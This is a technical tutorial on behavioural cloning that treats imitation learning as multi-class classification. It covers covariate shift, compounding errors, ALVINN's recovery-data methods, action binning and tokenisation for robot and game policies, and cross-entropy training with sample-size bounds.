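# Imitation as multi-class classification: learning from expert state-action pairs, and why errors compound

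## Policies, demonstrations and the difference between training and use

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert, who is usually a person but can be another program. Behavioural cloning, the simplest of these methods, pairs each situation the expert met with the action the expert took, and trains a classifier to predict the action from the situation. Engineers have trained robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars this way, and language models go through a similar first stage of training.

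An early success was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau described in 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network mapped camera images to discrete steering actions. The network was tiny by modern standards, with 30 by 32 input units, five hidden units and 30 output units. It nevertheless steered a vehicle across North America, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) recount in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*.

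### The terms, with a car in its lane

We can define the terms using a simpler car than ALVINN. This car drives along a road at a steady speed with a camera behind the windscreen. Ten times a second, a computer reads the image and issues one of three commands: steer left, go straight or steer right. The task is to stay in the lane.

The *state* is the input the computer receives at one step, in this case the current image. The *action* is the command it issues. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps states to actions. Some policies name a single action for each state. Others give each possible action a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. For an image taken slightly left of centre, these might be 0.02 for left, 0.38 for straight and 0.60 for right. The computer then either draws an action at random with those probabilities or takes the most likely one. The human driver's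 policy is π*, and the learned policy is π̂. Even the driver could not write down π*, so the only information available about it is a record of what the driver did.

Mathematically, a state must contain everything about the present that affects what happens next. A single camera image is not a full state, because it does not show how fast the car is drifting sideways. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the usual fix, which is to give the policy several recent observations at once, or a running summary of them.

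A *trajectory* is one complete run, the sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to the last state and action. The number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H. A one-minute drive at ten steps a second has H = 600.

To compare policies one also needs a score. Let the car earn a *reward* of 1 at every step it spends between the lane markings and 0 at every other step. The total over a run varies with wind and traffic, and with the policy's own random draws if it makes any, so the quantity of interest is the average over many runs:

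J(π) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H when π picks the actions.

If the driver averages 598 points out of 600 and the learned policy averages 540, the *performance gap* J(π*) − J(π̂) is 58 points, or nearly six more seconds outside the lane in each minute. The policy is compared with the driver even when the driver is mediocre. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let π* be an arbitrary policy, not necessarily the best one possible. A gap of zero therefore means only that the learned policy drives as well as this driver. The learner sees no rewards in training, and J is used only to evaluate the result.

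J is a reward here, so higher is better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) instead uses J for total cost and T for the horizon. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the reward is one minus the cost, then total reward is H minus total cost. The learned policy's extra cost then equals the performance gap, so a bound on one is a bound on the other.

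### Classification and the assumption behind it

Multi-class classification assigns each input one label from a fixed, finite list of three or more. A standard exercise is to sort photographs of fruit into apple, banana, orange and peach. People first label several thousand photographs by hand. Training then adjusts the classifier until its labels mostly match the human ones on one part of the collection, the training set. The rest, the test set, is used to measure how well the classifier labels photographs that were not used in training.

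The test result is informative under the assumption that all the photographs, including those the classifier will be given later, are independent draws from one fixed distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Independence means that one photograph gives no information about which will come next, and a fixed distribution means that the mix of fruit, lighting and backgrounds stays the same. If both conditions hold and the classifier mislabels 200 of 10,000 test photographs, its error rate on further photographs will be close to 2 per cent, give or take about 0.3 of a percentage point.

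Behavioural cloning applies this procedure to the car. The images are the inputs, the three commands are the labels, and whatever the driver did counts as the correct answer. The *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies the learner can end up with, for example those given by every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. Training searches Π for the policy that best reproduces the driver's recorded choices. The learner has no contact with the driver or the road from the end of recording until the learned policy starts controlling the car.

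The natural measure of success is the *per-step error* ε, the probability that π̂ and π* pick different actions, averaged over the states the driver visits. If ε = 0.01 and the driver stays in control for the whole one-minute run, the learned policy's action would differ from the driver's at six of the 600 steps on average.

### Why copy an expert at all

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward instead of demonstrations and finds a policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations, as cloning does, but uses them to infer the reward the expert was pursuing and then looks for a policy that earns it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as learning "why" the expert acts in a certain way, whereas cloning learns "how".

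The usual argument for cloning is that demonstrating a task is easier than specifying a reward for it. The lane-keeping reward above works only because the car's speed is fixed. If the policy also controlled the pedals, a parked car would earn the maximum reward. A reward for progress could be added, but it would have to be weighed against passenger comfort and the distance to other vehicles, and each new term is another chance to get the weights wrong. Osa and colleagues name driving and knot-tying as tasks that an expert can readily demonstrate but for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

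Cloning also removes the need for exploration. A car that learns from reward alone has to leave the lane, probably many times, before it can learn anything from the low scores. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, list the cost and danger of such experiments among the main reasons to use demonstrations. Foster and colleagues add that imitation tends to need less data in practice and is often much more stable to train.

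There is also theoretical support for imitation. Osa and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Sun and co-workers that imitation may need exponentially fewer samples than trial and error. In their method, the learner tries actions while the expert gives feedback on them, so the result does not carry over directly to a policy trained once on a fixed recording.

Cloning is sometimes the wrong method. Gammelli and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may be more effective if a good simulator makes trials easy to run and harmless. An inconsistent expert is also a poor one to imitate, and a clone is generally not meant to surpass its expert. Where a clear score exists, a common compromise is to clone first and then improve by trial and error. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, started from a network trained on human games.

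### Two state distributions

For the car, the i.i.d. assumption fails in two ways. The milder failure is that the images are not independent, since two taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. Santana points out that the standard training objective ignores this dependence, which matters less once training mixes pairs from different moments into small random batches. Shuffling does not add information, however. One hundred one-minute drives yield 60,000 labelled images but count as only 100 examples in the standard guarantee for basic cloning. Foster and colleagues show that this guarantee improves with the number of trajectories and, in the worst case, not at all with their length.

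The second failure is more serious and concerns the fixed distribution. When a policy π is run many times, each state occurs with some frequency at each step from 1 to H. Averaging these frequencies over the steps gives the policy's *state distribution*, d_π. The training images all come from the driver's distribution, d_π*, but once the learned policy is steering, the images it receives all come from its own distribution, d_π̂.

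An invented example shows how much this can matter. Sort the states by the car's position in the lane:

| Position of the car | Share of steps, driver steering | Share of steps, learned policy steering | Rate of disagreement with the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 97% | 80% | 1% |
| Close to a marking | 3% | 15% | 10% |
| Over a marking | 0% | 5% | 60% |

The disagreement weighted by the driver's shares is 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 10%, or about 1.3 per cent. This is ε, and a test on held-back recordings of the driver would produce the same figure. Changing only the weights, to the learned policy's own shares, gives 5.3 per cent, about four times as much. The bottom row contributes nothing to ε because the driver never crosses a marking. The disagreement there could be 100 per cent instead of 60, and no recording of the driver would reveal it.

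The shares differ because the policy's outputs determine its later inputs. A fruit classifier that mistakes a peach for an apple does not affect the next photograph. But if the learned policy steers left where the driver would have gone straight, the next image shows the car further to the left. The training set has few images like that because the driver rarely produced them, so the policy is less reliable there. A second wrong command takes the car further out, where examples are even rarer. One early mistake can therefore spoil many later steps, and in the worst case the performance gap grows with the square of the horizon.

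Machine-learning researchers call a mismatch between training inputs and later inputs *covariate shift*. Pomerleau had already identified it as one of the problems with ALVINN, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. A competent driver rarely strays, so rarely demonstrates how to get back.

Covariate shift often has an outside cause, such as snow on a road that the engineers filmed in summer, but in behavioural cloning it arises even on the same road in the same weather if the learned policy sometimes departs from the driver's choices. Santana lists several reasons for such departures, including a network too small to represent the expert's decisions, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, and delays between command and movement. If ε were exactly zero and the driver always did the same thing in the same state, the two distributions would coincide.

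Training directly for low error on d_π̂ is hard, as Ross and colleagues explain, because the policy determines both the errors and the distribution that weights them, so every change to the policy also changes how much each state counts. When the dynamics of the car and road are unknown, it is also impossible to calculate d_π̂ in advance, and the only way to sample from it is to let the policy drive. Behavioural cloning avoids both difficulties by minimising error on d_π*, for which data already exist, but this is a substitute for the real objective.

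How good a substitute it is varies from task to task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy acts, since success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it then reaches. But the survey also reports tasks that policies trained on fixed human demonstrations could solve and the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. In the lane example, if the recordings include a few gusts of wind and the driver's corrections, the policy may have seen enough to bring the car back to the centre within a step or two of its first wrong command. Without them, that command can lead to errors for the rest of the drive.

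## Turning recorded behaviour into labelled examples

Suppose the driver has recorded n = 100 one-minute drives, each a trajectory of H = 600 steps. To build the training set, engineers cut every trajectory into its 600 state-action pairs and stack all the pairs in one table. In general, n trajectories of H steps give nH rows, here 60,000. A few might look like this, with words standing in for the pixels:

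| Drive | Step | Input (camera image) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | Car near the centre | straight |
| 1 | 212 | Car a little left of centre | straight |
| 1 | 213 | Car further left | right |
| 1 | 214 | Car further left | right |
| 57 | 80 | Car near the centre | straight |

Training ignores the first two columns and takes the rows in random order. This removes any record that the image at step 214 followed from the command at step 213, or that the two commands to the right brought the car back to the centre a second later. If the driver had steered left by mistake at step 213, training would still treat that command as the correct answer.

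The table also omits the driver's reasons for each command. Any image feature that regularly accompanies a command can help predict that command, whether or not the driver was looking at the feature. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an ALVINN network that learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction, but in the other direction, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. The network had learned to rely on the ditch and had only weak detectors for the road itself.

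Losing the order of the rows does not hurt prediction of the driver's next command as long as the state is complete, because each row then contains everything relevant to its command. The order would help in judging whether a command was a good one, but cloning does not attempt that.

Engineers may also leave rows out. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, supplies 200 human demonstrations for each of 100 tasks. Idle frames recorded after a demonstrator has finished the task would only teach the robot to stand still, and the entry described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) never trains on them.

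### Choosing the input

If the input is a stack of recent images, engineers have to decide how many to include. A longer stack carries more information, but also more accidental patterns for the network to fit. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) compared different lengths on the racing game Trackmania, using networks that infer from video which keys a player pressed. Going from 5 frames (a quarter of a second) to 16 (0.8 seconds) brought no improvement. These networks also receive frames from just after the keypress, which a policy cannot have, so the result is only indirect evidence about policies.

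Robots usually have other sensors as well. The entry by Larchenko and colleagues combines images from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, with 21 numbers that describe the state of its base, torso, arms and grippers.

The input could also include past actions. The last steering command helps to show where the car is heading, but a policy that receives it may learn just to repeat it. Pomerleau guarded against a similar shortcut in the first version of ALVINN. One input unit carried the network's own earlier output on whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. This rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have scored well by copying its earlier output. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN* that the unit therefore received random values early in training, which forced the network to work out the answer from the image. The next version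 omitted the unit.

### Choosing the labels

Some actions are already discrete. The car has three commands, and a Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board. Encoding actions as classes takes more thought when a player can press several buttons at once.

One option is to give each button its own yes-or-no label, so that k buttons need k outputs. The other is to treat every combination as a class of its own, which gives 2ᵏ classes. That is 32 for the five keys of Trackmania but more than a million for 20 buttons. *Video PreTraining*, in which OpenAI researchers trained a network to play Minecraft, shows how fast the numbers grow. The game has 20 buttons and two directions of mouse movement, each cut into 11 steps, which makes 2²⁰ × 11², or about 127 million combinations. Many of these are pointless, such as walking forwards and backwards at once. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022)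 removes them and arrives at

3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 11² + 1 = 522,721.

The factors stand for three pairs of opposed keys (either one or neither), nine item slots or none, four independent buttons, and the mouse. The final 1 is for the inventory key, which can't be combined with any other action. Half a million classes were still too many, so the researchers separated the camera from the buttons and added a label for whether the camera moves. *GROOT* (2023), a later Minecraft player, adopted this scheme, with one classifier for more than 8,000 button classes and another for 121 camera classes.

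Combined labels are worth using despite their many classes because separate labels lose the connection between buttons. Suppose there is a box in the road, and the driver swerves left in half the recordings and right in the other half. Two separate classifiers will correctly give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. If the computer draws the two independently, it will press both buttons a quarter of the time and neither button another quarter of the time, so half its actions will be ones the driver never took. A combined label avoids this, but leaves many classes with few or no examples.

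A model can predict the labels one after another, each conditional on those already chosen, which keeps the connection between them without listing every combination. *TaskFrame* (2026) handles up to four simultaneous keys this way, with 26 classes for each. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) predicts the buttons first, then the vertical mouse movement, then the horizontal. With 21 steps on each axis, it needs 21 + 21 = 42 mouse labels. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) uses the same 21 steps but predicts both axes jointly, so it needs 21 × 21 = 441.

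Using a combined label is not always worth the trouble. Pillai and colleagues found that one with 32 classes did no better than five separate labels. But their networks receive the frames after the keypress, which probably make it clear whether the car went left or right. A policy facing the box in the road does not have those later frames.

The labels can also represent the expert's controls rather than the machine's parts. The BEHAVIOR robot has four torso joints, but its human operators controlled them with only two inputs, one for bending down and one for tilting. Larchenko and colleagues therefore predict two numbers instead of four. This is simpler and prevents the policy from producing torso postures that no demonstration contains.

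### Cutting a continuous action into bins

A steering wheel turns through a continuous range, say from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. To make this a classification problem, engineers cut the range into B equal bins and replace each recorded angle with the centre of its bin. Each bin is 90/B degrees wide, so the rounding error is at most 45/B degrees. That is 15 degrees with three bins and less than 0.2 degrees with 256. But finer bins have fewer examples each. With 256 bins, the 60,000 rows average 234 per bin, and the bins for sharp turns will have far fewer.

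Unequal bins give more precision where the expert needs it. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) lists 11 camera movements for Minecraft: 0, ±0.62, ±1.61, ±3.22, ±5.81 and ±10 degrees. If each movement is rounded to the nearest value, the error is at most 0.31 degrees close to zero but can exceed 2 degrees for a large turn. A player needs small movements to be accurate when aiming, but can correct a large turn afterwards.

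Past some point, extra resolution stops helping. In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model that writes its actions as whole numbers in ordinary text, so they could change the resolution freely. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the model succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time with a scale from 0 to 250, 94.7 per cent with 0 to 1,000 and 94.2 per cent with 0 to 4,000. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance over 2,000 test runs. The useful resolution will depend on the task, since threading a needle needs more than pushing a box.

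In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) point out that rounding error remains even with unlimited demonstrations, because the clone executes the bin's representative value rather than the expert's exact action. They prove that in the worst case this adds a loss at least proportional to H times the rounding error, on top of the loss from having too few demonstrations. Their upper bounds on this added loss lie between H and H² times the rounding error, but hold only for systems in which small disturbances die out.

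A network trained to predict the steering angle directly by minimising the average squared error will average over different good answers. If the driver passes the box at 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half, the average is zero, and the car hits the box. A classifier with discrete labels can assign probability to both sides and little to the middle, which *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives as one of the attractions of such labels. The policy can still switch between sides, because it chooses again at every step. Pomerleau reports that at a fork in the road, the first ALVINN network could favour both branches at once, and its steering often oscillated between them.

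### Action tokens in recent robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which are networks first trained on images and text and then trained further to control a robot. They produce text by repeatedly choosing a token, usually a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. If each bin becomes a token, the network can choose actions the same way. OpenVLA does this by reassigning the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary to bins, according to *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Goyal and colleagues object that the shared vocabulary limits the number of bins and that reassigning tokens damages what the network has learned about language.

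The usual scheme divides each dimension of the action into 256 bins and uses one token per dimension at each step. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, counted the tokens needed for one second of movement. A single arm with 7 dimensions and 5 commands a second needs 35, while a two-armed robot that folds shirts, with 14 dimensions and 50 commands a second, needs 700.

Another problem, besides length, is that at 50 commands a second each action is almost identical to the one before, so a network can predict most tokens by copying. Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task, where a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They kept the curves the same but sampled them at between 25 and 800 steps. The error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the network just repeated its first value. On real robots, policies with binned actions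 made no progress on clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding shirts at 50.

FAST compresses the movement before turning it into labels. It describes one second of each dimension as a sum of waves, using the same transform as JPEG image files, and rounds the size of each wave. It then merges common combinations of the rounded numbers into single tokens. The shirt-folding robot now needs 53 tokens for each second of movement instead of 700, and the slow single arm needs 20 instead of 35. The reduction is largest where the original labels were most repetitive. However, the resulting policy needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, while a comparable model that generates continuous actions needs 100.

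Compression also introduces the risk that a sequence of tokens won't decode into a complete movement. Bins avoid this because any sequence of bin numbers corresponds to some movement, even if it is a bad one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, note that FAST can fail in this way because its tokens expand into varying amounts of data. They instead train a network to do the encoding. Its first token gives a rough version of the whole movement and later tokens refine it, so the robot can act on the result wherever the sequence stops.

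A learned encoding may reproduce the demonstrations accurately and still be poor for control. Chen and colleagues compared 22 learned encodings. Those with large rounding errors did badly, but among the rest, accuracy was a poor guide to success, and in one subset the encodings with larger errors tended to succeed more often. The policies often produced token sequences that did not occur in the encoded demonstrations, and the usual training does nothing to keep the corresponding movements sensible. Chen and colleagues then trained the encodings to be easier to predict and more tolerant of wrong tokens, which raised success rates in simulation by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

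Cao and Xie reach a similar conclusion from theory. They construct a learned encoding that has a tiny average error on the expert's actions but loses a fixed fraction of the total reward when used. Plain bins are safer here because their error is bounded for every possible action, including those the expert never took. But they are also the least compact encoding, which is a difficulty in practice.

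Many robot models no longer output tokens. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes a shift towards networks that refine random numbers into a continuous action over several steps, and *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model. Larchenko and colleagues still train their network to predict FAST tokens as an additional task, but the robot executes continuous actions from a separate part of the network.

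### How many examples there really are

The 60,000 rows come from only 100 drives, and rows from the same drive are not independent. If the day was windy, all 600 rows of that drive show a windy day. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, avoid this problem by training a separate classifier for each step. If the drives are independent, so are the 100 images from step 300, and the standard theory applies to them. But the car would then need 600 classifiers with 100 examples each, and the one for step 300 would learn nothing from the examples at step 299. In practice, engineers pool the rows and train one classifier, which makes better use of the data but gives up the independence.

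A formula from survey statistics gives a feel for what lies between 100 and 60,000. If ρ is the correlation between the policy's errors at any two steps of the same drive, an error rate measured on all nH rows is about as precise as one measured on

nH / (1 + (H − 1)ρ)

independent rows. With ρ = 0 this is 60,000 and with ρ = 1 it is 100. A correlation of just 0.1 brings it down to about 985. Real correlations are stronger between neighbouring steps than between distant ones, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why another drive is worth more than a longer one. The BEHAVIOR data contain 211 million frames, which sounds inexhaustible, and yet there are only 200 demonstrations of each task.

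Because of this dependence, if engineers pick test rows at random, almost every test image has a near-copy in the training set, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later. Pillai and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data by recording, so that no recording appears in both the training and test sets.

### Rare actions that matter

Most of the rows are also uneventful. In the lane example, the car is close to a marking in 3 per cent of the rows, or 1,800 out of 60,000. If it stays there for about two seconds each time, those rows come from only about 90 occasions. Whether the car stays in its lane depends on the commands chosen at these moments, but a policy that chose the wrong command in all 1,800 rows and the right one everywhere else would still agree with the driver 97 per cent of the time.

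Trackmania has the same imbalance. Players press the forward key about four times as often as either steering key, so a program that always presses forward gets a respectable overall score. One of the better networks Pillai and colleagues trained was right about 93 per cent of the time across all keys. It scored 0.92 for forward but only 0.65 for the brake, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious presses.

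A common remedy is to show the network rare cases more often. Pillai and colleagues give each training clip a weight of 1, plus 1/(f + 0.01) for every key pressed in it, where f is how frequent the key is. Suppose players press forward in 80 per cent of clips and brake in 2 per cent. A clip with forward alone then has a weight of about 2.2, and one with both keys about 35.6, so training draws the braking clip 16 times as often. *TaskFrame* instead gives rare kinds of action more weight in one of its training objectives. Both methods give braking more influence in training than its actual frequency would, so the network will tend to overestimate the probability of braking.

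Weighting doesn't help with states that have no rows. The driver never crosses a marking, so there are no examples of that state to weight by 16.

### How ALVINN dealt with these problems

Pomerleau ran into most of these difficulties between 1988 and 1991. The 1988 network was larger than the later one with five hidden units. Its 1,217 inputs were a 30 by 32 grid from the video camera, an 8 by 32 grid of distances from a laser range finder, and the light-or-dark feedback unit. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 steering outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right.

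An ordinary label would have been 1 for the correct output and 0 for the other 44. Pomerleau used a bell-shaped hill instead. The correct output had a target of 1.00, its neighbours on either side 0.89, and the next ones 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10. In the later network, with 30 outputs, the target for an output at distance d from the correct direction was

x = exp(−d²/10).

The correct direction could now lie between two outputs. When it lay halfway, the targets for the outputs on each side, starting with the nearest, were 0.98, 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and so on.

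In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that the hill made learning easier because slightly different road images, which call for slightly different steering, also have only slightly different targets. With ordinary labels, a small shift in the image can require one output to go from 1 to 0 and the next from 0 to 1. The hill also reduced rounding error, because the later network steered towards the centre of mass of the active outputs around the highest one and so could choose directions between its 30 bins.

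The first training data came from a program rather than a driver. The program drew 1,200 artificial road images, with the vehicle in many different positions. The label for each image was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through these images, the network chose an output within two of the correct one on about 90 per cent of new artificial images. It then drove a real van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

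But the artificial images took about six hours to generate, and they did not always resemble the real road. A network trained on gentle bends failed at a sharp one. Multi-lane roads would have required a far more complicated drawing program. Pomerleau therefore switched to live data. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour, and the network trained on the current camera image with the person's current steering direction as the target.

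This exposed two problems that had not appeared with the artificial data. A long straight stretch of road produced so many similar images that the network could forget what it had learned about bends and always steer straight ahead. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the network also received no examples of how to return there. Pomerleau had warned in 1988 that training must include recovery from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

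Pomerleau created the missing images with software instead of asking the driver to swerve on purpose. The software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, to show what the camera would have recorded from elsewhere on the road. It moved nearby parts of the image more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. Pomerleau also describes a version that shifted each image by a random distance of up to 1.25 metres and rotated it by up to six degrees.

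A shifted image needed a new label, because the driver's command was right only for the van's original position. The new label was the steering direction that would take the van from its imagined position to the point the driver had been heading for. If that point was seven metres straight ahead and the software shifted the image as if the van were half a metre further to the right, the new direction would be about four degrees to the left.

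To deal with the straight stretches, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 images and replaced 15 of them after each new camera image. In the version with shifts alone, he discarded the ten images the network handled best and five others at random. The random discards gradually removed images in which the driver had briefly steered the wrong way. In the version with rotations, new images replaced old ones with a similar steering direction, so a long straight could not displace the images of bends. Pomerleau found that about 50 rounds were enough, which took roughly five minutes of driving and used about 50 real images and 700 shifted copies. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not trained on.

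The method works only if the engineer can work out what the camera would record from a different position and has a simple rule for the right action there. Road-following meets both conditions, and working out the camera's view is fairly easy when the road is flat and the camera's height is known. If a robot has knocked over a cup of water, however, shifting the image does not show where the water went, and no formula gives the robot's next movement.

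## Fitting the classifier: empirical risk minimisation

Once the 60,000 rows are in place, training needs a way to score a candidate policy against them. The simplest score is the *0-1 loss*, which is 1 on a row where the policy's action differs from the driver's and 0 where the two match. The *empirical risk* is the average loss over all the recorded rows:

L̂(π) = (1/nH) × Σ 1[π(s) ≠ a]

The sum runs over all nH recorded pairs (s, a), and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A policy that disagrees with the driver on 900 of the 60,000 rows has an empirical risk of 0.015. *Empirical risk minimisation* sets π̂ to the policy in Π with the lowest L̂.

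The *population risk*, L(π), is the expected loss on the states the driver visits, taken over all the drives the driver might have made under the same conditions, not just the 100 on record. With the 0-1 loss, L(π̂) is the per-step error ε.

The two risks can differ greatly. Suppose a policy stores every recorded image with its command and steers left whenever it receives an image it has not stored. Its empirical risk is zero, but camera images almost never repeat exactly, so on a new drive it would almost always steer left.

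Storing the answers does work when there are few possible states. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analysed this case for a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state. The clone then errs only in states that no recording contains. If a state occurs with probability p at a given step, all n recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so that state adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error. This product is at most about 1/(2.7n), because common states are almost certain to be recorded and rare ones seldom come up. With |S| possible states, the expected error is therefore at most of order |S|/n. If the car's input were just one of 20 positions in the lane, 100 drives would reduce the expected error to at most about 7 per cent. For camera images, |S| is far too large for this to work, so the policy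 has to generalise from similar images.

### Replacing the 0-1 loss

Training a neural network means making many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The 0-1 loss gives no such direction, because it changes only when the network's highest-scoring action changes on some row. A tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change that action on any row, so the count stays at 900. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) adds that minimising the 0-1 loss directly is computationally hard, which is why most learning algorithms minimise a smoother substitute.

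For this substitute, the network first gives each action a a score z_a, which can be any number. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b, so the probabilities add up to one. The *log loss*, also known as cross-entropy, is −log π(a | s), where a is the driver's recorded action and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.01 if the policy gives that action a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01.

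Take an image where the driver steered right but the network prefers to go straight:

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Target (the driver's command) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient (probability minus target) | 0.09 | 0.67 | −0.76 |
| Score after one step | −0.09 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| New probability | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The loss on this row starts at −log 0.24, or about 1.41. Its gradient with respect to each score is the probability minus the target. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score for "right" and lowers the other two, mostly the one for "straight", which had most of the probability. Subtracting the whole gradient from the scores lowers the loss to 0.60 and makes "right" the most probable action.

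A step one tenth as large would have lowered the log loss from 1.41 to 1.31 but left "straight" with the highest score, so the 0-1 loss would not have changed. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so one step also changes its output on similar images.

A low average log loss ensures few errors. If the policy's most probable action is not the driver's, the policy gives the driver's action a probability of at most 0.5, so the log loss on that row is at least 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average log loss divided by 0.69. For example, if the average is 0.03, the error rate is at most 4.3 per cent.

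This guarantee is useless if the driver is inconsistent, because then even a perfect model of the driver has a substantial log loss. What matters in that case is the excess over the loss of the perfect model. A standard inequality limits the extra errors to

extra error rate ≤ √(2 × excess log loss),

where "extra" means above the lowest error rate that any policy could reach. An excess of 0.005 still allows up to 10 percentage points of extra errors. A network too small to represent the driver's policy may never get its excess close to zero, and the weights with the lowest log loss are then not necessarily those with the fewest errors.

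The policy with the lowest log loss is also the one that makes the recorded drives most probable. The probability of an entire drive is the product of the policy's probability for each command and the probability that the road and car produce each next image. The image probabilities do not depend on the policy, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the policy affects the total only through its log loss. Foster and colleagues base a guarantee for whole trajectories on this equivalence.

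### How many recordings are enough

The standard analysis of how far the population risk can be from the empirical risk assumes a deterministic driver and a finite policy class that is *realisable*, meaning that it contains the driver's policy π*. Since π* has an empirical risk of zero, minimisation returns a policy that makes no errors on the recordings. The danger is that a bad policy can also make no errors on them by luck.

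Consider a policy with per-step error ε. The share of steps on which it errs varies from drive to drive but averages ε, and it can't exceed 1 on any drive. The policy must therefore make at least one error on a fraction ε of drives or more. Its chance of getting through one drive without an error is at most 1 − ε, and its chance of getting through n independent drives is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−nε). Since Π contains |Π| policies, the chance that any policy this bad gets through is at most |Π| exp(−nε). Setting this equal to δ, the risk we are willing to take of an unlucky set of recordings, and solving for ε gives

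ε ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a class of one million policies and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 16.8. The bound is then 17 per cent for 100 drives and 1.7 per cent for 1,000, and a bound of 1 per cent requires about 1,700. The size of the class matters much less than the number of drives. Doubling |Π| adds only 0.69 to the logarithm, so keeping the bound at 1 per cent requires only about 70 more drives.

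The horizon does not appear in the bound, so the 60,000 rows count as only 100 examples. Suppose a policy is perfect in clear weather and always wrong in fog. If one drive in a hundred is foggy, the policy's per-step error is 1 per cent. But there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 drives include no fog, whether each lasts a minute or an hour. Foster and colleagues note that the bound is tight in general even if Π contains only two policies. It is often pessimistic, though, because a policy whose errors are spread evenly over the drives is easier to detect.

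The bound is far too pessimistic to give useful numbers for neural networks. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. The natural logarithm of that is about 11 million, so engineers would need more than 11 million drives to bring the bound below 100 per cent. They instead estimate a real network's population risk from drives they kept out of training.

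If the class is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the driver's policy, every candidate may make errors on the recordings. Training then has to compare imperfect policies by error rates that are themselves uncertain. The standard bound in this case is

L(π̂) ≤ lowest L in Π + 2√(log(2|Π|/δ) / 2n).

With the same million policies and 1,000 drives, the second term is about 19 percentage points, compared with 1.7 in the realisable case. It also shrinks more slowly, since halving it takes four times as many drives.

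### When the expert is inconsistent

Drivers do not always respond to the same image in the same way. Suppose that for one image the driver goes straight 60 per cent of the time and steers right 40 per cent. A policy that always goes straight disagrees with the driver 40 per cent of the time. A policy that chooses at random with the driver's probabilities disagrees more often, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the time, because its choices are independent of the driver's. A policy that minimises the 0-1 loss therefore always picks the most common action and discards the rest of the driver's behaviour.

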